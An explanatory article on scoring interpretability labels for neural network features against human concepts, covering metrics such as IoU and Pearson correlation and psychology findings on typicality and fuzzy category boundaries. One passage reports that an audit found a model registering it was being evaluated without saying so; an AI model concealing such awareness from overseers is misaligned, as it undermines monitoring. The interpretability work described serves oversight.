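# Should machine features be judged against human concepts that are graded and fuzzy?

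## What is compared when a machine feature is given a human label?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an artificial neural network. Much of the work is labelling, in which a researcher picks out one internal signal, looks at the inputs that make it respond, and gives it a short description in ordinary words, such as "dogs" or "legal clauses". Researchers usually check the description by comparing the signal's responses with judgements about where the description applies. Psychologists who study how people make such judgements have found that many human categories have better and worse examples, and cases on which people disagree. How much this matters for labelling networks depends on exactly what researchers compare.

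### Neurons, directions and latents

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. A neuron is one unit in a layer. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight set during training, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens, and each of its neurons has one activation per token. A neuron in an image network may have one activation for each region of the image.

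Neurons were the natural first thing to label, but many of them seem to respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them. On that view, researchers should label the combination. They can take a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted sum of many neurons' activations, which again gives one number per input, or they can train a second, small network to find useful directions.

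The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common network of this second sort. It takes the list of activations x at some point in a model and rewrites it as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a fixed direction, and each f(x) is a number that is either zero or positive. The f's are the SAE's latents. Training reduces the reconstruction error and penalises large latent activations, so nearly all the latents stay at zero on any one input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. Their largest SAE had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One of its latents responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The reconstruction is only approximate, with the SAEs accounting for at least 65% of the variance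 in the model's activations. Roughly 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Even with SAEs available, researchers have not settled what to label. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that most tools now use learned features or directions and few use neurons, but several groups have begun to argue for returning to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as SAEs do. Cammarata, at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, but says the figure shifts with what one views as "one thing". Tigges,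 Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise acknowledge in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what the researcher takes to be a single concept, so human concepts affect the work before researchers score anything.

The choice among neurons, directions and latents matters little for scoring, because each is a feature in the broad sense of a single internal signal that has one numerical value for each input.

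Researchers want explanations in words because a model's activations are lists of raw numbers that are opaque to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a system trained to put these lists into prose. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it helped to uncover cases in which the model registered that it was being evaluated but did not write this. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a growing concern at Anthropic that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning internally. If people are going to rely on labels such as "deception" to monitor a system, they need to know how good the labels are.

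### Two lists and a score

An explanation of a feature is a short text describing which inputs make it respond. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) reviews 19 earlier studies that scored such explanations in seemingly very different ways, and shows that nearly all of the scores have the same form. Each study starts by making two lists from a test set of inputs.

The activation vector holds the feature's response to every input in the test set. The concept vector holds a number between 0 and 1 for each input, recording whether or how far the named concept applies. A metric compares the two vectors and returns a score. Studies differ in the metric, the test set, the source of the concept vector, and whether each entry stands for a whole image, a pixel or a token.

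Several metrics need plain yes-or-no entries, so researchers first binarise the lists, which means turning graded numbers into ones and zeros by a cut-off. For activations they commonly count some top fraction, say the highest 5%, as "active" and the rest as "inactive". For concepts they round at one half. Write A for the set of inputs on which the feature is active and C for the set to which the concept applies. Then:

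- Recall is the share of active inputs that have the concept: |A ∩ C| / |A|.
- Precision is the share of inputs with the concept on which the feature is active: |A ∩ C| / |C|.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs in both sets, divided by the number in at least one: |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|.

Pearson correlation needs no cut-off. For each input, it multiplies the activation's deviation from its test-set average by the concept value's deviation from its own average. It then averages these products and divides by the two standard deviations. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and it is high when the activation is above average on just those inputs where the concept value is above average.

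Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the counting metrics with a test set of six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active only on pets, so its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), for "cat" (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), for "pet" (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and for "animal" (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The last column below adds the Pearson correlation, calculated from the same vectors.

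| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.71 |
| cat | 1/3 | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0.45 |
| pet | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1 |
| animal | 3/3 | 3/6 | 3/6 | undefined |

Recall gives "animal" full marks, although the neuron ignores half the animals. Precision gives full marks to "dog" and to "cat", which are both too narrow. IoU singles out "pet". So does Pearson correlation, which has no value at all for "animal" because a list of six ones does not vary and cannot rise and fall with anything. (Most of the 18 metrics that Oikarinen and colleagues compared failed at least one of their sanity checks, recall and precision among them.)

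Real activations are rarely all ones and zeros. Suppose the neuron's response is 8 to each dog, 4 to the cat and 0 to the rest. The three counting metrics don't change if the cut-off is below 4. But the Pearson correlation falls to 0.93 for "pet" and rises to 0.92 for "dog", so the two explanations nearly tie. This isn't obviously a mistake. A neuron with these responses might be a pet neuron that responds more to dogs or a dog neuron with some spill-over to cats, and we can't tell which from six pictures.

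Papers differ in which fraction they call "recall" and which they call "precision". Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a prediction of the activations. One could equally treat the neuron as a classifier and the concept labels as the right answers, which would swap the two names. They call their preference "an arbitrary choice", and it doesn't change how either fraction is calculated.

### Where the concept vector comes from

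The oldest source is a dataset that people have already annotated. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged several collections of images in which annotators had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel, and called the result Broden. Every class corresponds to an English word, and every pixel also carries one of eleven common colour names. Broden was meant to supply the "ground truth", the labels treated as correct in scoring. For each neuron, they counted the top 0.5% of activations as active and compared the active regions with the labelled ones. They called the neuron a detector for a concept if the intersection over union (IoU), the area of overlap divided by the total area the regions cover, exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, yet only about a quarter of the dataset's concepts match any neuron, according to a critique, *Artificial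 Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). Bau and colleagues warned that a neuron will score badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks.

A second source is crowd workers, who look at an input and say whether the description applies. The entry in the concept vector is the share who said yes. Bau and colleagues used raters more loosely, to check their own labels. Raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. For neurons that people had found interpretable in the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels humans had written. In the first layer they accepted 37% of the automatic labels, which Bau and colleagues attributed to Broden's small stock of colour and texture concepts. Studies of this kind usually show raters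 only the inputs with the highest activations, because paying people to label everything is expensive, so they measure only recall. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the match over all inputs, using a sampling method that cuts the cost about thirtyfold.

For language models, another language model usually takes the place of the crowd. This practice goes back to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and wrote an explanation. Given only that explanation and some text, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score was based on the correlation between predicted and real activations. OpenAI ran this on all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 explanations, about a third of one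 percent, scored 0.8 or better, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI listed several possible reasons, including that some neurons may represent concepts "that humans don't understand or have words for".

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still uses a version of this method, in which Google's Gemini Flash predicts from an SAE latent's description how strongly the latent will respond, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is again a Pearson correlation. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate passages from 0 to 3 for how well they fit a latent's description. Tigges and colleagues report that a judge model, given a neuron's description, can distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy contrast because most of it will have nothing to do with the description. Feldhus and Kopf worry more generally that the simulating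 model is itself opaque, so a high score may reflect either a good description or a simulator that is good at guessing patterns.

Finally, a researcher can generate the inputs. The researcher prompts an image generator with "dog", labels each picture it produces 1 for "dog", and labels pictures from an ordinary dataset 0. This takes little effort, but nobody has checked the 0 labels, and some of the ordinary pictures will have dogs in them.

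All four sources use categories that come from people. Annotators and crowd workers apply their categories directly. A language model has learned from human writing how to apply a word like "pet", and an image generator has learned it from captions. Using a model in place of a rater therefore keeps the human categories, though it may well change how consistently they are applied when filling in the concept vector.

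### What a feature responds to and what it does

The comparisons so far concern what activates a feature, but a feature also has effects later in the model, and these need a separate explanation. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make a capital letter more likely in the next word or add one to a count of sentences, and the explanation "full stops" would score equally well in both cases. Shone and Dunlap describe a real neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to output "John", both when the subject is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John.

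To test an explanation of a feature's effects, a researcher sets the feature's activation by hand and sees whether the output shifts as the explanation predicts. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), descriptions based on the texts that most activate a feature did better on a test of inputs, while descriptions based on the feature's effects did better on a test of outputs. The gaps were often as large as 15% to 30%, and combining the two kinds of description generally improved results on both tests. For each latent they discuss, Templeton and colleagues try to establish both that the concept is reliably present when the latent is active and that changing the latent changes the model's behaviour to match.

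In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues regard a feature's effects on the output as just as important as the inputs that activate it, but they restrict their framework to inputs, as most existing evaluations do. Testing effects by intervening on a feature still relies on a human category, because someone has to judge whether the altered output is more about bridges, or more deceptive, than before.

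Whichever list a paper formally calls the ground truth, researchers take the concept vector to be correct about the inputs. They count a mismatch against the explanation or the feature, and hardly ever against the labels. In the six-picture example, the monkey's entry under "pet" is 0, although some people keep monkeys as pets. If the neuron responded weakly to the monkey, its score would drop in the same way whether it had made an error or had picked up something true about pets that a 0 cannot record. The concept vector records a human category, and it is an open question whether human categories have the definite membership that such a list requires.

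## What have experiments shown about the centres and edges of human categories?

A list of ones and zeros suits a category that has a definition. On the classical view, which goes back to Plato and Aristotle, every category has one. The definition names features that are necessary (every member has them all) and jointly sufficient (anything that has them all is a member). For example, being unmarried and being a man are each necessary for being a bachelor, and together they are sufficient. On this view, all members belong equally, and we hesitate over an item only because we don't know enough about it or the definition.

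Familiar things are hard to define. In *Concepts*, a textbook chapter based largely on work by the psychologist Gregory Murphy, Klein tries defining a dog as "a four-legged animal that barks". But some dogs have three legs, and some lose their bark with age. The features that all dogs share, such as having blood, are common to many other animals. Failing to find a definition doesn't prove that there isn't one, and some terms, such as "prime number", plainly have one. The stronger evidence against the classical view comes from experiments, most of them on everyday nouns such as "furniture" and "fruit".

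### Better and worse examples

In a small study published in 1973, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch took six items from each of eight categories and asked people how well each item fitted their idea of what the category's name means. The ratings were reliable and predicted how quickly people could judge sentences of the form "A robin is a bird". Psychologists use the term typicality for how good an example of a category people judge an item to be.

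Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, then collected ratings on a larger scale. She systematically chose ten categories from common English nouns, including fruit, bird, vehicle, tool and furniture, and gave each 50 to 60 items. The 209 students in the analysis rated items from 1 (a very good example) to 7. The instructions told them that "some reds are redder than others" and that a retriever is a doggier dog than a Pekinese, regardless of which they would rather own. Researchers still use these ratings, recently to compare language models with people.

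Murphy's *The Big Book of Concepts* (2002), which the essay *Concepts Don't Work That Way* quotes, reports a reliability of 0.97 for the ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Figures this high usually describe averages over many raters, which can be very stable even when individuals differ considerably. The figure is therefore good evidence that a population shares an ordering from trout to eel, but weaker evidence that any two people would give the same ratings.

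On Rosch's scale, a rating of 7 meant that the item fitted the category very poorly "or is not a member at all". The bottom of the scale therefore mixes poor members with non-members, and anyone who reuses the data can't tell whether raters considered an item rated 6.5 a poor member or a non-member.

Typicality affects much more than ratings. In the passages from Murphy, people confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a chicken is one, and they also identify pictures of typical members faster. When people list members of a category, they tend to list the typical ones, and an item's typicality correlates with how often people list it at 0.63 on average. They learn the typical items of an artificial category before the atypical ones, and they learn the category faster from mostly typical examples. Typicality also affects inference. People who hear that robins have caught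 a disease are more inclined to expect it in other birds than people who hear the same about eagles.

Rosch also studied what a category's name brings to mind. In an earlier study of colours, people decided as fast as they could whether two patches were the same. Hearing the colour's name in advance sped up their answers for two identical patches of a good red and slowed them for two identical patches of a poor one. The effect disappeared when the name came at the same time as the patches, so the name must have prepared people for something, and that something was closer to a good red than to a poor one. Rosch found a very similar effect with everyday objects. The classical view has difficulty explaining all these results, because a definition applies equally to every item that meets it.

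### Where typicality comes from

Familiarity only partly explains why some items are more typical of a category than others. As Klein notes, most people see rugs as often as tables, but only tables are typical furniture. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested a different explanation. They drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the things a word refers to may be linked by overlapping similarities, as relatives are, without all sharing any one feature.

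Rosch and Mervis's simplest illustration is a category with four members, whose attributes are AB, BC, CD and DE. No attribute is common to all four. They score each attribute by the number of members that have it, so A and E score 1 each, and B, C and D score 2 each. A member's family resemblance is the sum of its attributes' scores, which is 3 for AB and DE, and 4 for BC and CD. Their hypothesis predicts that people will find BC and CD more typical than AB and DE.

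To test this on real categories, they used 20 items each of furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. Four hundred students each saw six items and had 90 seconds per item to list its attributes. Two judges removed attributes that were clearly false and added listed attributes to any other items they clearly fit. The correlation between family resemblance scores and typicality ratings ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

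Of the six categories, four had only one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and two had none. Some of these shared attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, were also true of many things outside the category. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. For fruit the numbers were 16 and 0. Rosch and Mervis suggest that this is why definitions seem so plausible. If people think of a car and a truck when they hear "vehicle", they'll feel sure that vehicles have a great deal in common, even if they can't name anything that a blimp and a wheelbarrow share.

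These correlations can't show what causes what, since people learned the categories long before the experiment. Rosch and Mervis also built artificial categories from strings of letters and controlled how much each string had in common with the others in its category. People learned the strings with more shared letters sooner, identified them faster afterwards and rated them as more typical. Overlap with a contrasting category had the opposite effect. This is fairly strong evidence that shared attributes can produce typicality.

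### The edges of a category

Nothing so far rules out a sharp boundary. A penguin can be a poor example of a bird and still be fully a bird, and whether typicality implies degrees of membership is a separate dispute. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked about membership directly.

Thirty Princeton undergraduates saw 540 pairs of items and categories, such as "apple" and "fruit", and decided whether each item belonged to its category. They judged all the pairs again in a second session. *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories* (Hampton, Dubois and Yeh, 2006) gives the interval as four weeks, but Murphy's account gives it as two. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category, on a scale that went up to 10. Ten more looked for pairs in which the item and the category merely overlap, such as dogs and pets. Some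 dogs are pets and some are not, so people might answer differently only because they thought of different dogs.

The students agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers on clear cases, accepting chairs as furniture and rejecting cucumbers. They disagreed about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers about them between sessions. Murphy reports that people reversed themselves 22% of the time on intermediate items, but less than 3% of the time on the best examples and the clear non-members. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because inattentive students would have changed their answers about chairs and cucumbers too.

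Hampton (1998) reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's published item-by-item results in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*. After excluding pairs that any of the ten judges had marked as overlapping, and one category left with too few items, Hampton worked with 482 of the 540 pairs. For 324 of these, about two thirds, between 5% and 95% of the answers were "yes". This shows that unclear cases are easy to find in everyday categories such as fish, furniture and disease. It doesn't show how often people meet such cases in ordinary life, because the lists deliberately included many doubtful items.

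An item's average typicality predicted how often people accepted it as a member of the category well, with a correlation of 0.89 over all items. Among the 324 disputed items, the correlation was still 0.85 after Hampton adjusted for differences in the mix of items between categories. The fit was nearly perfect for birds but much looser for fish, where items with typicality between 5 and 6 got anything from 20% to 90% "yes" answers.

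Thirty-six items departed markedly from the overall pattern, many for an understandable reason. People accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than the typicality ratings predicted, and they accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. In these cases the ratings seem to reflect how a thing looks or how people use it, while the yes-or-no answers also reflect some knowledge of biology. People rated orange juice as more typical of fruit than their membership votes would predict, presumably because they associate it strongly with fruit. Typicality therefore predicts membership fairly well on average but poorly for particular items.

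### Goals and context

McCloskey and Glucksberg asked students whether items belonged to categories without telling them the purpose of the question. Perhaps the edges of categories look blurred only because no purpose was given. For example, someone planning the look of a living room may count a television as furniture, while someone planning its electrical sockets may not.

Purposes clearly matter, at least for typicality. Barsalou (1985) studied categories that people form to serve a goal, such as things to save from a burning house or things not to eat on a diet. These also have better and worse members, but the ordering follows what Barsalou called an ideal, a property relevant to the goal. The best things to save are valuable and hard to replace. The best examples of what not to eat on a diet are the foods with the most calories, however unusual they are. An ideal can therefore favour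 an extreme member of a category, whereas family resemblance favours an ordinary one.

Point of view also changes how typical people find the members of ordinary categories. Hampton and colleagues describe a study by Barsalou and Sewell in which people ranked vehicles or foods quite differently depending on whether they were asked to think as a suburban housewife or a farmer. In another study they describe, people who read a sentence about a bird crossing a farmyard then read "chicken" faster than "robin", which reverses the usual advantage. A typicality rating given without context may therefore reflect the context the rater assumes by default as much as the category.

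Hampton and colleagues tested whether stating a purpose settles borderline cases, using eight categories of 24 items each. Sixty students at the University of Chicago, in three groups of 20, made yes-or-no judgements and repeated them three to four weeks later. One group had no context. Another had technical purposes, such as classifying fish for a government agency that monitors ecology. The third had practical ones, such as setting up an internet news group about fish. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, a stated purpose did not generally reduce either disagreement between people or changes of mind. Only one condition produced a significant change, and its instructions had implied a situation as well as a purpose.

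With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. In an unpublished study by Braisby and Franks, by contrast, the perspective people took affected whether they would call an Easter egg or a scrambled egg an "egg". But in this experiment, people who knew exactly what the classification was for were still unsure about many of the same items, which counts against the idea that blurred edges come mostly from badly specified questions.

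### How many versions of a word are in use

Two people who disagree about whether bookends are furniture may share a concept of furniture and be unsure how to apply it, or they may have somewhat different concepts. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the different concepts that people attach to the same noun.

They recruited 1,799 people online. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each person had one target, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions of the type "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question came up twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't guessing. Average agreement between people was only 50%, and it ranged from 33% to 62% across words. (The lower end of this range is puzzling. On a question with two options, two people picked at random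 from a large group should match at least half the time, so the measure can't be a plain rate of matching answers.)

The researchers then sorted people into groups with a statistical model. The model adds a group only when this explains the answers sufficiently better, and it accounts for how often people contradicted themselves in the experiment. It found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. To estimate how many more groups exist in the whole population, Marti and colleagues used a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In their summary, they report at least ten to thirty variants of meaning for common nouns. For animals, the chance that two random people belong to the same group was between 14% and 70%, depending on the word.

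In a second experiment, 1,000 other people gave yes-or-no answers about properties, such as whether a finch is smart, and the model found similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful.

The experiments behind these numbers measured which things people find similar and which properties they ascribe to them. They never asked whether an item is a finch, so the numbers are not a count of different category boundaries. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale may still pick out exactly the same birds as penguins. The variation might therefore hardly show up in a concept vector for a label such as "penguin", though it would for one such as "graceful animal".

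People in the study were largely unaware of the variation. When they were asked how many others out of 100 would share their answer, they guessed about two thirds on average, almost regardless of whether the true share was near zero or near 80%. So an annotator working alone would often not know that a label was unusual.

### Four findings that need separating

These experiments are often cited together as evidence that concepts are fuzzy. They support at least four findings, and researchers measure each one in a different way.

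| Finding | How researchers measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Items differ in typicality | Ratings of how good an example an item is | A trout is a more typical fish than an eel |
| Some items are borderline cases | Whether people find the item clearly in, clearly out, or neither | Bookends as furniture |
| People disagree with each other | The split between "yes" and "no" answers in a group | From 5% to 95% "yes" on 324 of Hampton's 482 items |
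| People are inconsistent | The share who change their answer on a second occasion | 22% for intermediate items, under 3% for clear ones |

Items that clearly belong to a category can still differ in typicality, as robins and penguins do among birds. High typicality also doesn't guarantee that people will accept an item as a member. One item in McCloskey and Glucksberg's appendix has an average typicality of 8.04 out of 10, yet participants placed it outside the category in slightly more than half of their answers.

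People can also disagree about an item that none of them finds borderline. A cook and a botanist can both be certain whether a tomato is a fruit and give opposite answers. Hampton asked 20 new participants whether items were clear members, clear non-members, or members only in some technical or loose sense. For 20 of the 324 disputed items, more than 85% of responses were "clear member" or "clear non-member". Some of the original disagreement about these items may have come from a few slips, but it can't have arisen because people generally found the items hard to place.

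The most useful distinction is between people disagreeing with each other and one person answering inconsistently. Suppose that 70% of answers to "Is this furniture?" are "yes". If everyone is undecided and says "yes" with a probability of 0.7 each time, a person asked twice will give different answers 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If instead 70% of people firmly believe that the item is furniture and 30% firmly believe that it isn't, nobody will change their answer. A researcher who asks each person only once can't tell these two populations apart, because both give 70% "yes" answers.

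Real populations appear to lie in between. A reversal rate of 22% is well above zero but well below what we'd expect if everyone were undecided about items that split a group 70 to 30 or more evenly, so part of the disagreement seems to come from people with settled and different views. Individuals mostly waver on the same items that divide the group, and Hampton reports a high correlation between the two. Someone collecting labels would still need to distinguish them, because adding raters will reveal a split in opinion, but detecting wavering requires asking the same raters again.

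### Prototypes and exemplars

These results have two competing explanations. According to prototype theory, a person stores a summary of a category's characteristic properties, with more weight on the more common ones. For birds, wings and feathers would get high weights, eating worms a lower one, and living in Antarctica one near zero. To classify an item, the person adds up the weights of its properties and counts it as a member if the total passes a threshold.

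According to exemplar theory, a person remembers individual examples of a category, perhaps hundreds, rather than any summary of it, and compares a new item with all of these examples. As Klein describes it, the person totals the similarities for each category and assigns the item to the one with the highest total.

Both theories predict typicality effects. On prototype theory, a robin is typical because it has many of the heavily weighted properties, and on exemplar theory, because it resembles many of the birds a person remembers. Both theories can also accommodate varying answers about borderline cases. On prototype theory, bookends are close to the threshold, so small shifts in the threshold or the weights will change the answer between people or from month to month. On exemplar theory, answers vary because people have met different examples and recall different ones on different days.

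Other evidence is needed to separate the theories. In 1968, Posner and Keele taught people to sort dot patterns that were distortions of originals they never saw. Afterwards people sorted the unseen originals better than they sorted new distortions, as if they had worked out the average. Exemplar theorists can reply that each original resembles all of its stored distortions. They can also cite a 1991 experiment by Allen and Brooks, in which people learned an explicit rule for sorting detailed pictures. When a new picture closely resembled an old one but the rule put it in the other category, people often sorted it with the old one, which is hard to explain unless they remembered particular pictures. Many researchers now accept that people use both summaries and remembered examples, in a mixture that may depend on the category and the task.

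## Is membership itself a matter of degree, or only typicality?

Category membership is graded if an item can belong to a category only partly. Typicality ratings alone can't show that this happens, because a penguin can be a poor example of a bird and still be fully a bird.

### Typical odd numbers

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated two of Rosch's experiments with sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable, and with four categories whose definitions everyone knows: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure. People rated some members of every category as better examples than others, and they were faster to confirm that the better examples belonged. According to Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, participants ranked 8 as a better even number than 34 and were quicker to agree that 8 is even.

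In a third experiment, Armstrong and colleagues asked new participants whether membership in each category is a matter of degree, and then had them rate the examples. Everyone said "even number" is all-or-none, but they still tended to rate 8 above 34. Many said "fruit" is all-or-none too.

So typicality ratings and response times can't distinguish a category with a definition from one without. This removes an argument for graded membership, but it doesn't show that "fruit" has a definition or a sharp boundary. It also doesn't affect McCloskey and Glucksberg's finding of disagreements about bookends, because they asked about membership, not typicality.

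The participants' view that "fruit" is all-or-none is weak evidence that it is. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, takes this view as a sign that people are too confident that common words have clear definitions. When Hampton interviewed people in depth about eight category terms, only four of the terms had any feature that could be a necessary condition, and people couldn't identify those features.

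Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a concept may have two parts, a core that determines membership and an identification procedure for recognising members quickly. In an example that Laurence and Margolis quote, clothing, hair and voice help us identify someone's gender, while the core has to do with sexual organs. On this dual theory, typicality comes from the identification procedure and doesn't affect membership. But Laurence and Margolis object that if nobody can define "fruit", adding a prototype doesn't supply the missing definition. They suggest, more modestly, that people may treat many typical properties as signs that something is a bird rather than as what makes it a bird. An ostrich would then show fewer of these signs but still be fully a bird.

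### Asking about membership directly

In *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*, Kalish (1992) explained the difference between typicality and membership to 19 students and had them rate both for 32 items. The scale for membership in "bird" ran from "not at all a bird" to "completely a bird", with seven graded steps in between, so that absolute and graded answers were equally easy to give. The two control categories were "female", which Kalish assumed to be all-or-none, and "red", which comes in degrees.

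For "female", about 80% of the membership answers were absolute, compared with 46% of the typicality answers, so the students treated the two questions differently. Membership answers were significantly more graded for animals than for "female", and the difference was much clearer for artefacts such as vehicles and clothing. Fewer than 10% of the answers about whether a hummingbird is a bird were graded, compared with 40% for a penguin. This makes the penguin a weaker example of an atypical but full member than it is usually taken to be. However, the students always rated typicality first, and those ratings showed a similar pattern across categories. Kalish accepts that one set of answers may have influenced the other.

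A second experiment avoided ratings. Twenty other students read about pairs of people who disagreed, for instance over whether a strange animal was a lizard, and said whether one of the two had to be wrong. A fact will settle whether 17,341 is a prime number, but two people can agree on everything a neighbour has done and still disagree about whether the neighbour is friendly. The students rarely judged disputes about defined categories such as "triangle" to be unresolvable. They did so significantly more often for animals, and the contrast with defined categories was again stronger for artefacts such as tools and cups. The answers also varied within each kind. Among animals, 42% thought that people could legitimately disagree about a lizard, but only 20% thought so about a dog.

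Pilot participants often explained that the two people might be using different criteria, such as an animal's appearance and its biology. Each criterion could give a yes-or-no answer by itself. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't expect facts to settle every question of membership, but weaker evidence that they think membership comes in degrees.

Later work also found a difference between artefacts and living things. Hampton describes a study in which the features of an imagined building changed step by step from those of a church to those of an art gallery. People became steadily less likely to call it a church, and the probabilities of their calling it a church and calling it an art gallery tended to add up to one. When an animal had a mixture of two species' features, people were reluctant to put it in either category.

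### The case for two separate measures

Two papers from the 1990s, one by Osherson and Smith and one by Kamp and Partee, argue that typicality and degree of membership need separate explanations. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, sets out their arguments and replies to them. Write M for an item's degree of membership, from 0 to 1, and T for its typicality. Osherson and Smith begin with the penguin:

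M(robin) = M(penguin) = 1, but T(robin) > T(penguin)

Since the two measures come apart, they conclude that different mental processes lie behind them.

They add that M cannot go above 1, whereas T seems to have no ceiling. A perfect apple that is also perfectly red is a better example of a red apple than of an apple. If it is also round and shiny, it is a still better example of a round, shiny red apple, and we can keep adding adjectives. The same is true of some single words. The more aggressive and hateful people are, the more typical they are of bullies, with no obvious limit.

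Kamp and Partee approached the question from logic. They wanted "a tomato is a fruit and not a fruit" to be false even if the tomato is a borderline case, and they developed a theory of vagueness that gives this result. It can assign degrees of membership to borderline items, but it assigns exactly 1 to every clear member. Robins and penguins are both clearly birds, so the theory cannot explain why a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin, and typicality would need a separate explanation.

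### Hampton's threshold model

Hampton agrees that membership (M) and typicality (T) are different measures but argues that both can depend on the same thing. On a piano, for example, the bottom notes are clearly not high, people are unsure about some in the middle, and the top notes are all clearly high, although each is higher than the last. Osherson and Smith's reasoning would imply that "high" depends on something other than pitch, which is plainly wrong.

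For concepts, the counterpart of pitch is an item's similarity s to the concept. Typicality rises steadily with s, and the chance of a "yes" follows an S-shaped curve:

T = a + b·s, with b > 0

M = Φ((s − θ) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal function, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. As in prototype theory, people say "yes" when an item's similarity passes a threshold. Here the threshold varies between people and occasions, with an average of θ and a spread of σ, and M is the share of thresholds that the item passes. Robins and penguins both pass nearly all of them, so nearly everyone calls both birds, but T is still higher for robins.

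The model can also accommodate the apple example. Osherson and Smith compared one apple with increasingly specific concepts, which doesn't show that typicality has no maximum for any single concept. The bully example is harder to explain. Hampton has to supplement similarity with closeness to an ideal, and then argues that typicality and membership both rise with it.

Hampton's 1998 analysis fitted this curve to the 482 items in 17 categories from McCloskey and Glucksberg's study. Since different students had supplied the ratings and the decisions, nobody could have been trying to make the two agree. After a correction for the different shares of non-members in the lists, the best fit was:

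P("yes") = Φ(−2.91 + 0.57·T)

By this formula, an item with a typicality of about 5.1 has an even chance of a "yes". Moving from 4 to 6 raises the chance from about 26% to 70%, but moving from 8 to 10 raises it only from about 95% to nearly 100%. The predicted and actual chances correlate at 0.93, so typicality accounts for 86% of the variation. Part of this fit comes from easy items, such as "car" as an animal, which any theory would predict correctly. Without the items that almost everyone rejected, the correlation is 0.90.

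Since the cumulative normal function never quite reaches 0 or 1, it has odd implications. If being a physical object counts even slightly towards being furniture, a mountain is furniture to some minute degree, and a penguin is very slightly less of a bird than a robin. Hampton thinks this conflicts too sharply with what we believe and offers a curve that does reach its limits. Let L be the similarity below which nothing is a member, and H the similarity above which everything is:

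- M = 0 if s is below L
- M = 2·[(s − L) / (H − L)]² from L to the midpoint
- M = 1 − 2·[(H − s) / (H − L)]² from the midpoint to H
- M = 1 if s is above H

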